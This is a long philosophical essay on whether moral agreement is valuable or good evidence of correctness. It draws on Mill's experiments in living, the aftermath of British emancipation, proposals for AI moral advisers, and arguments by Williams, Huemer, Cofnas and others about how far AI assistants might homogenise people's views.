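Neither side could claim complete success. Where freed people could get land, they left the plantations even when planters offered higher wages. Higher pay could even lead them to work fewer hours, because they needed only a limited amount of cash. Planters replaced them with contract labourers from India, China and Madeira. But leaving a plantation is different from refusing to work, and the planters' difficulty was that people would no longer work on the planters' terms.

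Emmer concludes that freed people lost income, life expectancy and educational progress. He says the evidence is thin, because once they moved off the plantations nobody recorded their births, deaths, illnesses or earnings. He calls slavery terrible. If he is right about the losses, they arguably strengthen the moral case against it, because people who accepted a lower income to escape the plantations showed how much they minded being there. Emmer sees the same choices as a sign that slavery had left people unprepared for a market economy.

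The favourable accounts were selective too. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the abolitionist L. Maria Child declared on the title page of *The Right Way the Safe Way* that the British West Indies had "proved" emancipation safe. The same year, an article in The Atlantic Monthly answered the claim that black people would not work without force, but it examined only the smaller islands, on the grounds that Jamaica needed its own article or even a book. Freed people on the most crowded islands had little spare land to move to, so their continued work for planters is weaker evidence of what they would have chosen with more options.

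Whether the experiment succeeded depends on whether one judges it by sugar production, income or the consent of the people living under the new arrangement, and no experiment can settle which measure to use. Anderson uses consent because she holds that the principles of right and wrong are those that people could all agree to live by. On this view, people's refusal to accept a rule they live under is direct evidence against it. Someone who rejects that theory would give refusal less weight, although it would still be evidence about how people fare.

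Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and interpret an experiment. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of free labour, and she argues that they won more freedom than white abolitionists' theoretical arguments would have given them. Emmer's account partly supports her, since the freed people he describes declined the role that abolitionists had imagined for them.

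Parliament voted for emancipation in the British colonies before anyone knew how it would turn out, so the results of the experiment cannot explain why British opinion turned against slavery. The historian Christopher Brown's *Making Sense of Moral Change* traces the campaign against the slave trade to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Seymour Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* takes up a long dispute about why Britain freed its slaves. The results mattered later, when people in countries that still had slavery could argue about what had happened in the British colonies as well as what might happen.

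### Why the experimenters need to differ

The escapes to the North were informative because slavery and free labour existed side by side. If every state had allowed slavery, slaves would have hated it just as much, but their masters could have claimed that nobody had anything better. Ryan Muldoon's *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (2015) develops this kind of comparison into a general theory. He thinks Mill's basic problem is the pressure to conform, which breeds mediocrity. Muldoon justifies a society's rules by people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else, whereas many political philosophers justify them by reasons that all citizens can share.

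According to Schliesser, Muldoon reads Mill as holding that a society's arrangements are better justified when fewer people share the same idea of a good life. If everyone shares one outlook, an arrangement may seem to work only because of that outlook. That explanation becomes less likely if people with very different values have been free to try alternatives and still keep the arrangement. Muldoon therefore expects experiments to show why some existing practices succeed, as well as which ones to replace.

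Different people also notice different results of the same experiment. After emancipation, planters watched the sugar crop and abolitionists looked for pious farmers, while many of the freed people cared more about independence than about wages. A society made up only of planters would have learned only how emancipation affected sugar production. Muldoon thinks large experiments like this one can teach people how to treat one another, as well as what kind of life is good for each of them. In his view the process never ends, because people keep finding new ways of living together.

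### What a model trained on text cannot add

Anderson aimed her warning about simulated deliberation at philosophers, but it also applies to an AI assistant that advises people on how to live.

1. Some evidence about how to live comes only from people who live in a new way.
2. A language model's advice draws on reports of ways of life that people have already tried.
3. If most people follow similar advice, fewer of them will try anything else.
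4. Therefore, a population that follows such advice will produce less new evidence about how to live, however well it reasons about the old evidence.

The second premise would hold even for a very capable model. It might combine old reports into an idea that nobody has tried, but the idea would remain a hypothesis until somebody lived by it. People who follow the model's advice produce some evidence, since their lives go well or badly and later models may learn from what they write. But if nearly everyone follows the same advice, there is hardly anyone living differently to compare them with. The third premise is more doubtful, because there is little evidence of how AI affects the way people live.

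Suppose people in 1830 had consulted an assistant trained on everything written about Caribbean labour, including plantation accounts, slaveholders' treatises, abolitionist pamphlets and some testimony from slaves. By reasoning carefully from these, it might have recommended something like Condorcet's gradual plan. It could not have reported how freed people would use their freedom, because nobody yet knew. An assistant trained in 1860 could have given a partial answer, but it would have relied mostly on planters and officials, because the freed people had left so few records.

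### Three replies on behalf of AI

One reply is that AI could lead to more experiments in living. Friends who want to share a house and bring up their children together can ask an assistant for a draft agreement, a budget and accounts of how similar households fell apart. Mill thought society offers people a small number of moulds to save them the trouble of forming their own character. If people stay in those moulds for lack of ideas or practical help, an assistant could help them leave.

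This helps more if different people get different suggestions. Plans for living could become more alike, as the stories of the AI-assisted fiction writers did. If an assistant suggested shared houses to a million people, that would be one large experiment, and people would learn less from it than from many smaller, more varied ones.

Another reply is that most experiments fail and some hurt people. Mill conceded the first point, writing that few people's experiments would be likely to improve on established practice. Kyle Swan explains in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (2007) that Mill allowed others to think badly of someone's private choices but not to interfere with them. But a whole way of life is seldom entirely private. Parents who join a commune take their children with them, and children were subjects in both James Mill's experiment and Owen's. An assistant that warned people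 away from arrangements that had repeatedly gone wrong would prevent suffering. Mill could hardly object, since he wanted the young to learn the established results of human experience. But the assistant might also discourage ways of life that are merely rare, because next-word prediction favours what is common.

The third reply is that an experiment that settles its question should end in agreement. Nobody proposes preserving slavery somewhere for comparison, and Mill wanted people to try new practices so that the good ones could become customs. Learning from an AI assistant what earlier experiments showed is much like learning physics from a textbook.

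This is right about slavery, and it counts against keeping every question open for ever. But emancipation mainly showed that people would not accept slavery if they had a choice. It left open what the terms of free labour should be. The University of Bath post compares abolition with the recent British campaign for a Living Wage, which is still working on those terms. A society can agree completely that slavery is wrong while its members try many ways of organising work. Some answers also go out of date, and Mill wanted original people around to notice "when what were once truths are true no longer".

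### What the farm visits add

In history A of the meat example, people visit farms before they change their minds. A visit lets them make new observations, which an assistant cannot do from old reports. If farmers have changed how they keep animals since the assistant's training, visitors can find out. This evidence has faults, since farmers choose what to show, and visitors may recoil from sights that are unpleasant but not cruel. A visit is also not an experiment in living, because the visitors go home and live as they did before.

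An actual experiment would involve living differently. Some households could give up factory-farmed meat for a year and record what they spent, how they felt and whether they went back to it. A farmer could let her hens out of their cages and see whether she could still make a living. These trials would test the worry about poor households more directly than any argument could.

The comparison with slavery only goes so far. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) apply the history of abolition to the movement against animal farming, but they ask why the campaign succeeded, not whether it was right. Anderson's method depends on people accepting or resisting the rules they live under, and hens cannot petition or testify. They can do something a little like escaping if a farmer opens the barn door. Whether they go out would show what they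 prefer, but no trial of farms or diets could by itself settle how much their preferences should count against a family's food bill.

Not everyone has to visit a farm. If 30 of the 1,000 people went separately and reported honestly, an assistant could pass on what they found, giving the whole population new evidence. If nobody went and all 1,000 asked an assistant, they could still discuss farms well, but only as farms were when the developer trained the assistant.

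## The case that agreement on correct moral views is the aim

Mill welcomed agreement on true opinions, but he cared a great deal about how people reached it. His opponents think he cared too much. They hold that many moral questions have a correct answer, and that the sooner everybody accepts it the better. Their argument is easiest to assess on a question that few readers will find hard, such as whether a husband may force his wife to have sex with him, which the law in many countries once allowed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 husbands in a town think this is wrong and the other 100 do not.

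1. On some moral questions, one view is better than its rivals.
2. People who hold a worse view tend to act on it, or to support customs and laws that reflect it, and this harms others.
3. As long as people disagree about such a question, some of them hold a worse view.
4. Therefore, it is a gain if those people adopt the better view, so that everyone agrees.
5. The people they would have harmed benefit whatever caused the change.
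6. Therefore, agreement on the better view is a gain even if a machine brings it about, and a larger gain if the machine brings it about sooner.

The diversity of opinion in this town harms the women married to the 100 men. Nobody would try to increase that diversity by persuading another 400 husbands of the minority view. Speed matters too. If the 100 change their minds at an even rate over thirty years, they will hold the worse view for an average of 15 years each, or 1,500 years in total. If advice from AI assistants shortens the process to ten years, the total falls to 500. Anyone who regrets the AI's role has to explain why that regret should outweigh sparing women a total of 1,000 years of marriage to men who think they may rape them.

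In this argument, the benefit comes from each person holding the better view, and agreement is what results when everyone does, not a good in itself.

A follower of Mill would mainly dispute the claim that the benefit of a change of opinion doesn't depend on its cause, because people who change their minds without knowing why may easily change back. That risk supports teaching them the reasons as well, but it does little to justify leaving their opinions alone in the meantime.

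### What moral progress could be

Whether a change like this counts as moral progress depends on how we define moral progress. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), begin with examples that most people would accept, such as equal rights for women and the end of the cruellest punishments, and work out what they have in common. In each, the new state of affairs conforms better to valid moral norms or better realises sound moral values. They call such a change an improvement from a moral point of view, but do not think every such improvement is moral progress.

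If a natural change in the environment wiped out many deadly germs, people would be much better off, but it would be odd to call this moral progress. The roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates over about five and a half centuries is a harder case. One explanation is that rulers punished violence more effectively and trade gave people a reason to be peaceful towards strangers. If so, the initial fall may owe little to anyone's conscience. Similarly, the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire in 212, possibly to collect more tax or recruit more soldiers.

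Buchanan and Powell reserve the term "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that involve people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. They also accept a weaker sense, which includes improvements people make out of self-interest but not those that happen without human action, such as a harmful germ dying out.

If the 100 husbands changed their minds only because an assistant told them to, the change would be an improvement and would count as progress at least in the weaker sense, though less clearly in the robust sense. It could become robust progress later. Buchanan and Powell think that people came to accept the norm against killing as their own, and no longer refrain from murder only because they fear punishment. They also suggest that improvements with other causes can create the conditions for genuine moral progress. Similarly, a husband might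 at first defer to an assistant and later understand what he would have done to his wife.

They list ten types of moral progress, including better moral concepts, such as the concept of sexual harassment, and better compliance with norms that people already accept. In another type, people rightly stop condemning something, such as interracial marriage or lending money at interest. This type complicates the contrast between agreement and diversity, because when everyone agrees that people may marry whom they like, marriages become more varied.

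Buchanan and Powell measure moral progress against the existing situation and do not think it requires a final destination. The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further. According to the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice's *The Munich Lectures in Ethics 2019* (2019), a summary of his lectures, he denies that there are moral truths waiting to be discovered. He thinks moral truths emerge as people make progress, and are the parts of a moral tradition that stay stable as it keeps improving indefinitely. For Kitcher, progress means solving or partly solving present problems. Similarly, doctors made progress against smallpox without any idea of what perfect health would be.

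Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, distinguishes two kinds of problem. In problems of exclusion, people complain about their treatment and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, oppressed people have absorbed their society's judgements and do not complain. Suppose the wives in the town also believed that a husband was entitled to sex. Everyone would then agree, but the problem would be worse because no one would be pointing it out.

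Kitcher's account therefore changes the argument for agreement but doesn't refute it. People can't aim at a set of truths that already exists, but they can aim to agree that something is a problem and on how to solve it. They also need a way to find the problems that nobody mentions. Kitcher proposes that societies listen to complaints and regularly review which ideals and identities they consider appropriate for different groups. An AI assistant might help with this review by asking why so many wives thought as they did, but merely reporting prevailing opinion would not help.

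### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The philosopher J. L. Mackie would have rejected the first premise if it means that one moral view is objectively better than another. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he argued that there are no objective values, partly because people disagree so much about morality.

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies and between periods.
2. One explanation is that people perceive objective values, but that most of them perceive them badly.
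3. Another is that people's moral codes reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. The explanation from ways of life is the better one.
5. Therefore, people's moral codes give us little reason to believe in objective values.

Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not the other way round. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, describes a case that fits his view well. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

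Defenders of objective values reply that people often share principles but apply them in different circumstances or disagree about the facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Mackie accepted that this explains some disagreements but thought it could not explain them all, because people often condemn things out of an immediate reaction rather than by applying a general principle.

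Even if Mackie was right that there are no moral facts, a weaker form of the argument for agreement can still hold. He thought that people have to make morality, not discover it, and that one of its purposes is to counteract their limited sympathy for one another. He could call a code that lets husbands rape their wives worse than one that forbids it, because it serves that purpose badly. He could not say that the 100 husbands were mistaken about a moral fact, but their wives benefit whether or not such a fact exists.

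### Correctness as what people would agree on

Some philosophers have tried to explain how moral views can be correct by asking what people would agree on if they reasoned well. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), for example, Michael Smith started from the fact that people can want very different things without making any obvious mistake. If what is worth wanting depends on what each person happens to want, moral claims can be true only relative to a person. To avoid that result, he proposed that something is desirable only if all fully rational people would want it.

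Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains what Smith meant by "fully rational." Fully rational people have no false beliefs, know every relevant fact, reason correctly, imagine their options fully, do not suffer from depression or apathy, and have desires that fit together. Smith did not count people as rational just for reaching the right moral conclusions, because that would have made his claim that fully rational people would agree true by definition.

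Smith's view allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar, and that he would have the same reason if he shared the preference. Sobel replies that everyone would then have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes. Some people want to dress fashionably only as long as they enjoy it, while others want to be the sort of person who dresses well even if they stop caring about it. It is hard to see why knowing more facts would make these groups agree.

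Sobel also asks us to imagine a woman who reasons exactly as Smith recommends and then discovers that other people, reasoning just as well, ended up with different desires. On Smith's theory, she has no reason to do anything. Sobel thinks it is coherent to say that her projects give her reasons even if they give other people none.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that morality is objective, but he now thinks his original argument for that conclusion "leads to a dead end". He tries instead to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent who can know the world and satisfy desires in it. This does not prove that the original theory was wrong, but he no longer supports it, and it was one of the most explicit attempts to tie correctness to agreement.

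In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit held that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's agreement. But he worried that if people would still disagree even in ideal conditions, none of them could rationally trust their own moral beliefs. He therefore claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. This prediction is hard to test because nobody has ever been in those conditions.

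Parfit supported his hopes by arguing that three rival traditions in moral philosophy lead to the same conclusions. In the versions he thought best, each offers a test for moral principles:

- The Kantian test is whether everyone could rationally will that everyone accept the principle.
- The consequentialist test is whether things would go best if everyone accepted it.
- The contractualist test is whether nobody could reasonably reject it.

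Parfit argued that the same principles pass all three tests. If he is right, defenders of the three traditions would agree about which acts are wrong but could still disagree about why. One might say that marital rape is wrong because the world would be worse if people generally accepted it, and another might say that it is wrong because no wife could be expected to accept a principle that permitted it. Parfit also reached his result only after revising the theories, so someone who prefers an unrevised version need not accept it.

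### Why ideal agreement does not make actual agreement valuable

Even if correct views are those on which people would agree in ideal conditions, more agreement does not always bring people closer to correctness. Anyone who multiplies 17 by 24 carefully will get 408. Suppose that 12 pupils in a class of 30 get this answer, while the others make various mistakes. Then everyone else copies a confident pupil who has written 398. The pupils now agree completely, as 30 careful pupils would, but none of them has the right answer.

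Smith's and Parfit's theories both rely on a list of ideal conditions, such as full information and sound reasoning. Agreement is an improvement by the standards of either theory if people reach it by coming closer to those conditions, but not necessarily if they reach it by sharing a source. Agreement produced by an assistant's house view might even fail Parfit's test, since the house view could be one of the distorting influences he wanted to exclude.

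Smith's theory gives another reason for caution. He thought we should treat our fully rational selves as advisers, not as models to imitate. A perfectly informed adviser would know how little time we have and how easily a confident voice persuades us, so she might want us to consult several people who disagree, even though all perfectly informed advisers agree with one another.

### Questions with more than one good answer

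The third premise is true by definition as long as one view is better than its rivals. But value pluralists, who share Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine goods often conflict, would say that on many moral questions no view is better than all its rivals. For example, one woman might give up a career in medical research to care for her father at home, while another accepts a research post abroad and pays for her father's care. A pluralist can say that both chose well, and that everyone would be mistaken if they came to agree that only the first woman's choice was decent.

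Buchanan and Powell similarly allow that an improvement in one respect may bring a society a loss in another, and that there may be no way to tell which is greater. They also mention the dispute between cosmopolitans and liberal nationalists, who agree that all people have equal moral worth but disagree about how much more we may do for fellow citizens than for foreigners. People can therefore make progress by agreeing on a principle while reasonably disagreeing about what it requires.

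Pluralism does not make every moral disagreement reasonable. Almost no pluralist thinks marital rape reflects a reasonable weighing of competing goods. But pluralism does show that the argument for agreement applies only to some questions, and people need to know which ones. An assistant that gave everyone the same firm answer about marital rape would help, but one that did so about the care of elderly parents would do harm.

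### Proposals for AI moral advisers

Some philosophers have proposed using AI to improve people's moral decisions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that would help people live up to their own values. One example is a woman who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in the nearest bin. People also fall short of their own standards because they are in a hurry or are still influenced by prejudices they consciously reject.

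The adviser would ask its user what she cares about and work out rules that fit her answers. It would then collect the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they met her standards. A user who cared about animals could find out which eggs to buy or which restaurant served meat from non-intensive farms.

Giubilini and Savulescu took their model from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react. This imaginary being knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It is impartial, unemotional and consistent, but otherwise like an ordinary person. The proposed adviser would also be unemotional and consistent, but it would use each user's own values, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get different advice on the same question.

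Such an adviser would produce only limited convergence by itself. It would tend to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, such as which farms treat their hens well, but it would leave disagreements about values in place and might widen them by making each user more consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu also want features that would bring users closer together. A panel of moral experts would set filters to stop the adviser from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. Surprising advice would also make users reconsider. A user who has chosen utilitarian principles might hear that she should give half her income to charity, and decide to give a third or conclude that she is not a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu think that moral relativism is indefensible, and hope that the adviser would gradually lead people towards more objective moral codes and "perhaps even"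 become a persuader.

That hope conflicts with their main defence of the adviser, that it respects people's autonomy because they supply the values. Once it persuades them to adopt other values, someone else has to choose those values. The filters raise the same difficulty, because every user would share any mistake the experts made. A panel in 1900 might well have stopped the adviser from helping two men who wanted to live together as a couple.

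Later proposals differ in how much they leave to the user. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) want to use AI to reduce the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias on moral judgements in medicine. Their test case is deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys, and their system would combine programmed moral principles with learning from human judgements. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant modelled on Socrates, which would question users about their facts and logic but leave the verdict to them. This fits Mill's concerns better, since people who agreed after such questioning would be more likely to know why they agreed.

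An ordinary chatbot often has default answers, so its effect depends partly on how good those answers are. Suppose that 60% of people hold the better view on each of ten questions, and that 95% hold the assistant's answer to each question after using it. If the assistant's answer is the better one on eight of the ten, the average share of people holding the better view rises from 60% to 77%. On this measure, the assistant would do more good than harm if it were right on more than about 61% of questions.

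This is a serious point in favour of AI-driven convergence, because it shows that an assistant can be useful without being infallible. But on the two questions that the assistant gets wrong, the share of people with the better view falls from 60% to 5%, which leaves far fewer people to notice the mistake. The average doesn't show this fall, and it counts every question equally. If one of those two mistakes harms more people than the eight successes help, the town, or the world, is worse off.

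### Whether people would converge on the right view by default

Some people hope that these errors will correct themselves, because humanity will come to hold the right moral views once it has enough time, wealth and intelligent advice. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse share the aim of getting people to hold the correct view and act on it, but they think most people probably won't, even in reasonably good conditions.

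They begin with the agreement that already exists. People with very different outlooks all value health and wealth, but that may be because these are useful for almost any purpose. Somebody who thinks only pleasure matters and somebody who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure a disease. But if technology let them redesign human life, the first might choose uniform bliss, which the second would regard as nearly worthless because people in that state would have hardly any preferences. People also conform to avoid disapproval or conflict, as in the Mormon case. And because people have done little moral reflection so far, their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

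MacAskill and Moorhouse are also wary of relying on past moral progress. People with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction, since their values are a product of that history. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, prevailing values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian, and people might be just as satisfied with them. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case the trend might not survive if human labour loses its economic value.

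Even if the progress was genuine, its causes may not help with the questions that remain. Women and enslaved people campaigned for themselves, but the chickens humans slaughter, about 200 million a day, cannot do that, and neither can people who do not yet exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that developers might create digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. That would be an extreme version of what Kitcher calls false consciousness, and listening to complaints would not reveal it.

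Better advice may not solve the problem, even though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. People who start with different values and reflect in different ways might reach different conclusions without making any mistakes. They may also choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or not want to follow the advice they get. For example, someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that after endless reflection she would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present.

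Their main argument is that convergence on the right view is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people are more likely to reach the correct beliefs, but those beliefs may seem so strange that few want to act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require them to give up too much. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before. If realism is false, there is no reason to expect people to reach the same view, because each person decides which intuitions to trust and how far to revise them. Even two people convinced that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasurable.

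The harm that worse moral views do depends partly on whether people act on their views. A husband may agree that he has no right to force his wife to have sex and still do it. Persuading him helps her only if it changes what he does, so counting the people who hold the better view may overstate the benefit.

The rest of the essay weakens the argument less than it might seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value the future could contain, and they assume that even small moral errors could lose most of it. By that standard, people would have to agree about nearly everything that matters. The town needs agreement on only one question, which people with incompatible ideas about the best possible future can easily reach. The comparison with walkers also assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth as they reflect. If the arguments for the correct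 view are much stronger than the others, people who reflect may be more like walkers going down into the same valley from different sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this possibility and think we should act mainly as if it is true, partly because our efforts would then achieve more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in an outcome in which only some people reach the right view and then bargain with the rest. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could offer the majority something in return for treating those minds well. Bargaining has dangers, since people can also make threats, and it works only if the minority still exists and has something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore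 worry that if only a few people hold power, none of them may hold the correct view.

The same worry applies if power is widely spread but an assistant has brought nearly everyone to one mistaken view, because hardly anyone would be left to propose the bargain. So people whose only aim is agreement on correct views still have a reason to want dissenters on questions where the correct view is far from clear, such as how to treat digital minds. They have no such reason to want 100 husbands in the town to keep their views.

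## When agreement is evidence that a view is correct

Anyone who wants people to agree on the correct view has to know which view that is. Agreement can be evidence that a view is correct if people reached it independently. If five people count the hens in a barn separately and all get 212, there are very probably 212 hens. But if four of them asked the fifth, their agreement adds no evidence to the fifth person's count.

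### What would best explain the agreement

While Mackie asked what best explains moral disagreement, Bernard Williams asked in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) what would best explain moral agreement if people ever reached it. In science, he wrote, we can hope to converge on an answer because it "represents how things are". Geologists in different countries agree on the age of the Earth because evidence from rocks led them to it. Williams saw no such hope for general ethical questions. He allowed that everyone might one day share an ethical outlook, but he thought it would be a mistake to believe that ethical facts had guided them there.

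This suggests that agreement supports a view only if the best explanation of the agreement is that the view is right.

Williams based his doubt about ethics on a comparison with colour. Science can explain why grass looks green to us, and the same explanation shows that colour vision reliably helps us find our way around the physical world. So learning where our colour judgements come from gives us no reason to drop them. The social sciences might similarly explain how a society's ethical ideas help its members find their way around their social world. But people can live in many different social worlds, and the explanation would not show that this one is the best, which is what we want to know. Science can also explain why some observers get colours wrong, as when a colour-blind person confuses red and green. Williams thought we have no comparable theory of error for ethical outlooks, and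 many other explanations of why they differ.

Williams made an exception for words like "brutality" and "coward", which describe and judge at the same time. Farm workers who share the idea of brutality can agree that a man who kicks a hen is brutal, and they will change their minds if they find out that he tripped. Their agreement depends on what happened, so Williams accepted that they can know the kick was brutal. He denied that people could know in the same way whether brutality is the right idea to judge by, or what is right in general.

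In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright said that a subject has "cognitive command" if, whenever two people disagree about a question in it, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way, for example by missing evidence or reasoning badly. He excepted cases where the question is vague or where people merely differ in how much evidence they require. If one person counts 212 hens and another counts 209, somebody has miscounted. If one person finds a joke funny and another doesn't, neither need have made a mistake, and if everyone laughs, that shows only that they share a sense of humour.

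Agreement is therefore good evidence of correctness only on questions where disagreement would mean that someone had gone wrong. Theories like Smith's and Parfit's, on which people would agree under ideal conditions, imply that many moral questions are like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions without error, which implies that some are not. So Wright's condition may hold for marital rape but not for the care of elderly parents.

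Williams allowed for one kind of ethical objectivity. People might converge on a way of life because it suits human needs and motives, and this could show that it was the best life for human beings, though he doubted that human nature would single out one way of life. The convergence would have to be uncoerced. He imagined Martians threatening to destroy the planet unless humans agreed on an ethical outlook. People might well agree within a couple of generations, but the threat would explain their agreement, so it would not be evidence that the outlook was good. If the Martians then withdrew the threat, without replacing it with a myth or stopping people from reflecting, and people still lived contentedly in the new way, that would be a reason to think well of it.

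### Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral views have been converging in the way Williams thought impossible, towards liberalism. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He points out that this outlook has gained ground on many questions over several centuries. Slavery, once widely accepted, is now illegal in every country. Murder has become much rarer. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2011. Support for torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting has also fallen.

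His argument can be set out as follows.

1. Societies around the world have moved in a liberal direction on many different questions.
2. If liberal values are objectively correct and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect this.
3. If people's moral views came only from emotions, genes and culture, so much movement in one direction would be a remarkable coincidence.
4. Therefore, the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually recognised this.

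Huemer's account requires only that a few people at any time recognise moral truths slightly better than their neighbours. He does not think that most people are good at recognising them. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted toleration for all believers, later reformers could more easily argue for including atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are on average less biased than their opponents and more likely to be influential, for instance as writers or professors. He adds that liberal values do not look like the product of bias, since both evolution and culture would lead people to favour their own group.

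Huemer argues that a moral truth can explain a historical event without causing it, because an explanation can work by showing that the event was likely. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to come to see it as unjust and abolish it. He compares this with mathematics, where people form reliable beliefs about numbers even though numbers do not cause anything.

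The weak point in Huemer's argument is the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, since his opponents deny this. He has to show that it explains the history better than its rivals do.

### Wealth, power and imitation

One rival explanation is that people become more liberal as they become richer and safer. Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and safe for centuries while they oppressed everybody else. He also considers the idea that slivery suited farming economies better than industrial ones, but asks whether it was then a coincidence that votes for women became popular and torture unpopular in the same period. It need not have been, because industrial towns may have helped several campaigns at once by giving workers, women and former slaves their own wages, newspapers to read and places to organise. Campaigners also borrowed each other's arguments, so the abolition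 of slavery and the later movement against racism were not independent of each other.

Better government is one explanation for the fall in Europe's homicide rate, and it may explain much of the fall in violence elsewhere. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, cites a study of skeletons from the Americas before Columbus, in which 13.4% of hunter-gatherers showed signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7% of people from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states. He thinks the states' rulers simply kept better order, and doubts that people discovered murder was wrong when they moved to cities. Similarly, the murder rate in the United States has roughly halved since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder less in 1990 than they do now.

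Cofnas's main explanation is that most people have always hated being enslaved, beaten or bullied, and that liberal rules spread as more of them gained the power to resist. After the American colonists had fought for their own freedom, a slave later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard that the Massachusetts constitution declared all men born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, the men who proclaimed liberty and equality in 1789 banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why these revolutionaries, if they had recognised a moral truth about equality, applied it only to people like themselves. Huemer could answer that they, like Locke, saw only part of the truth, so this evidence does not clearly favour either side.

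Cofnas adds that sympathy for people we know makes it easier to extend rules to them, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* extended many white readers' sympathy to slaves. He argues that sympathy evolved because it helped animals care for relatives and cooperate, not because it revealed moral truths. A realist can reply that feeling another person's suffering may be how we find out that causing it is wrong. Cofnas does not claim to have refuted realism. He concludes that convergence on liberal values does not by itself support either side, because we can explain it without assuming that those values are objectively true.

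If Cofnas is right, Huemer's argument for truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes is much weaker, but the agreement may still be evidence. For Anderson, people's refusal to accept the rules they live under is direct evidence against those rules, and on Cofnas's account that refusal drove the change in opinion about slavery. Such refusal would not have promoted the opposite view as well, because slaves would not have risked their lives to remain slaves. The change is therefore not homogenization, even if no moral truth guided it.

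Power can also produce agreement that is poor evidence. Williams approved of asking whether people accept a justification of their rulers' power only because of that power. If serfs and lords all agree that God gave the lords their land, the lords' control of courts and churches may explain the agreement. So agreement deserves more trust if it emerges as the weak become able to object than if the strong could have imposed it.

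A third rival explanation for agreement is imitation. Countries copy their neighbours, join international organisations, sign treaties and give in to pressure. The members of the United Nations did not each arrive independently at the principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the organisation adopted in 1948 after long negotiation. The nearly 200 countries that now ban slavery did not all reach that position independently either.

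Huemer accepts something similar about individuals. He says that most people today believe slavery is wrong because their culture taught them so, and that most Americans in the South two centuries ago would have learned the opposite. He compares this with his own belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He could not explain how scientists calculated the figure, but he knows it because he relies on a society with a reliable way of finding out. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that ordinary people know slavery is wrong. However, it means the evidence lies in how the society came to its view, and the millions of people who later learned that view at school add no further evidence.

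### Why people who only copy add nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) with an imagined guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is further evidence for it only if she would be more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false. If she would agree either way, we learn nothing new from her agreement, or from that of a thousand followers like her.

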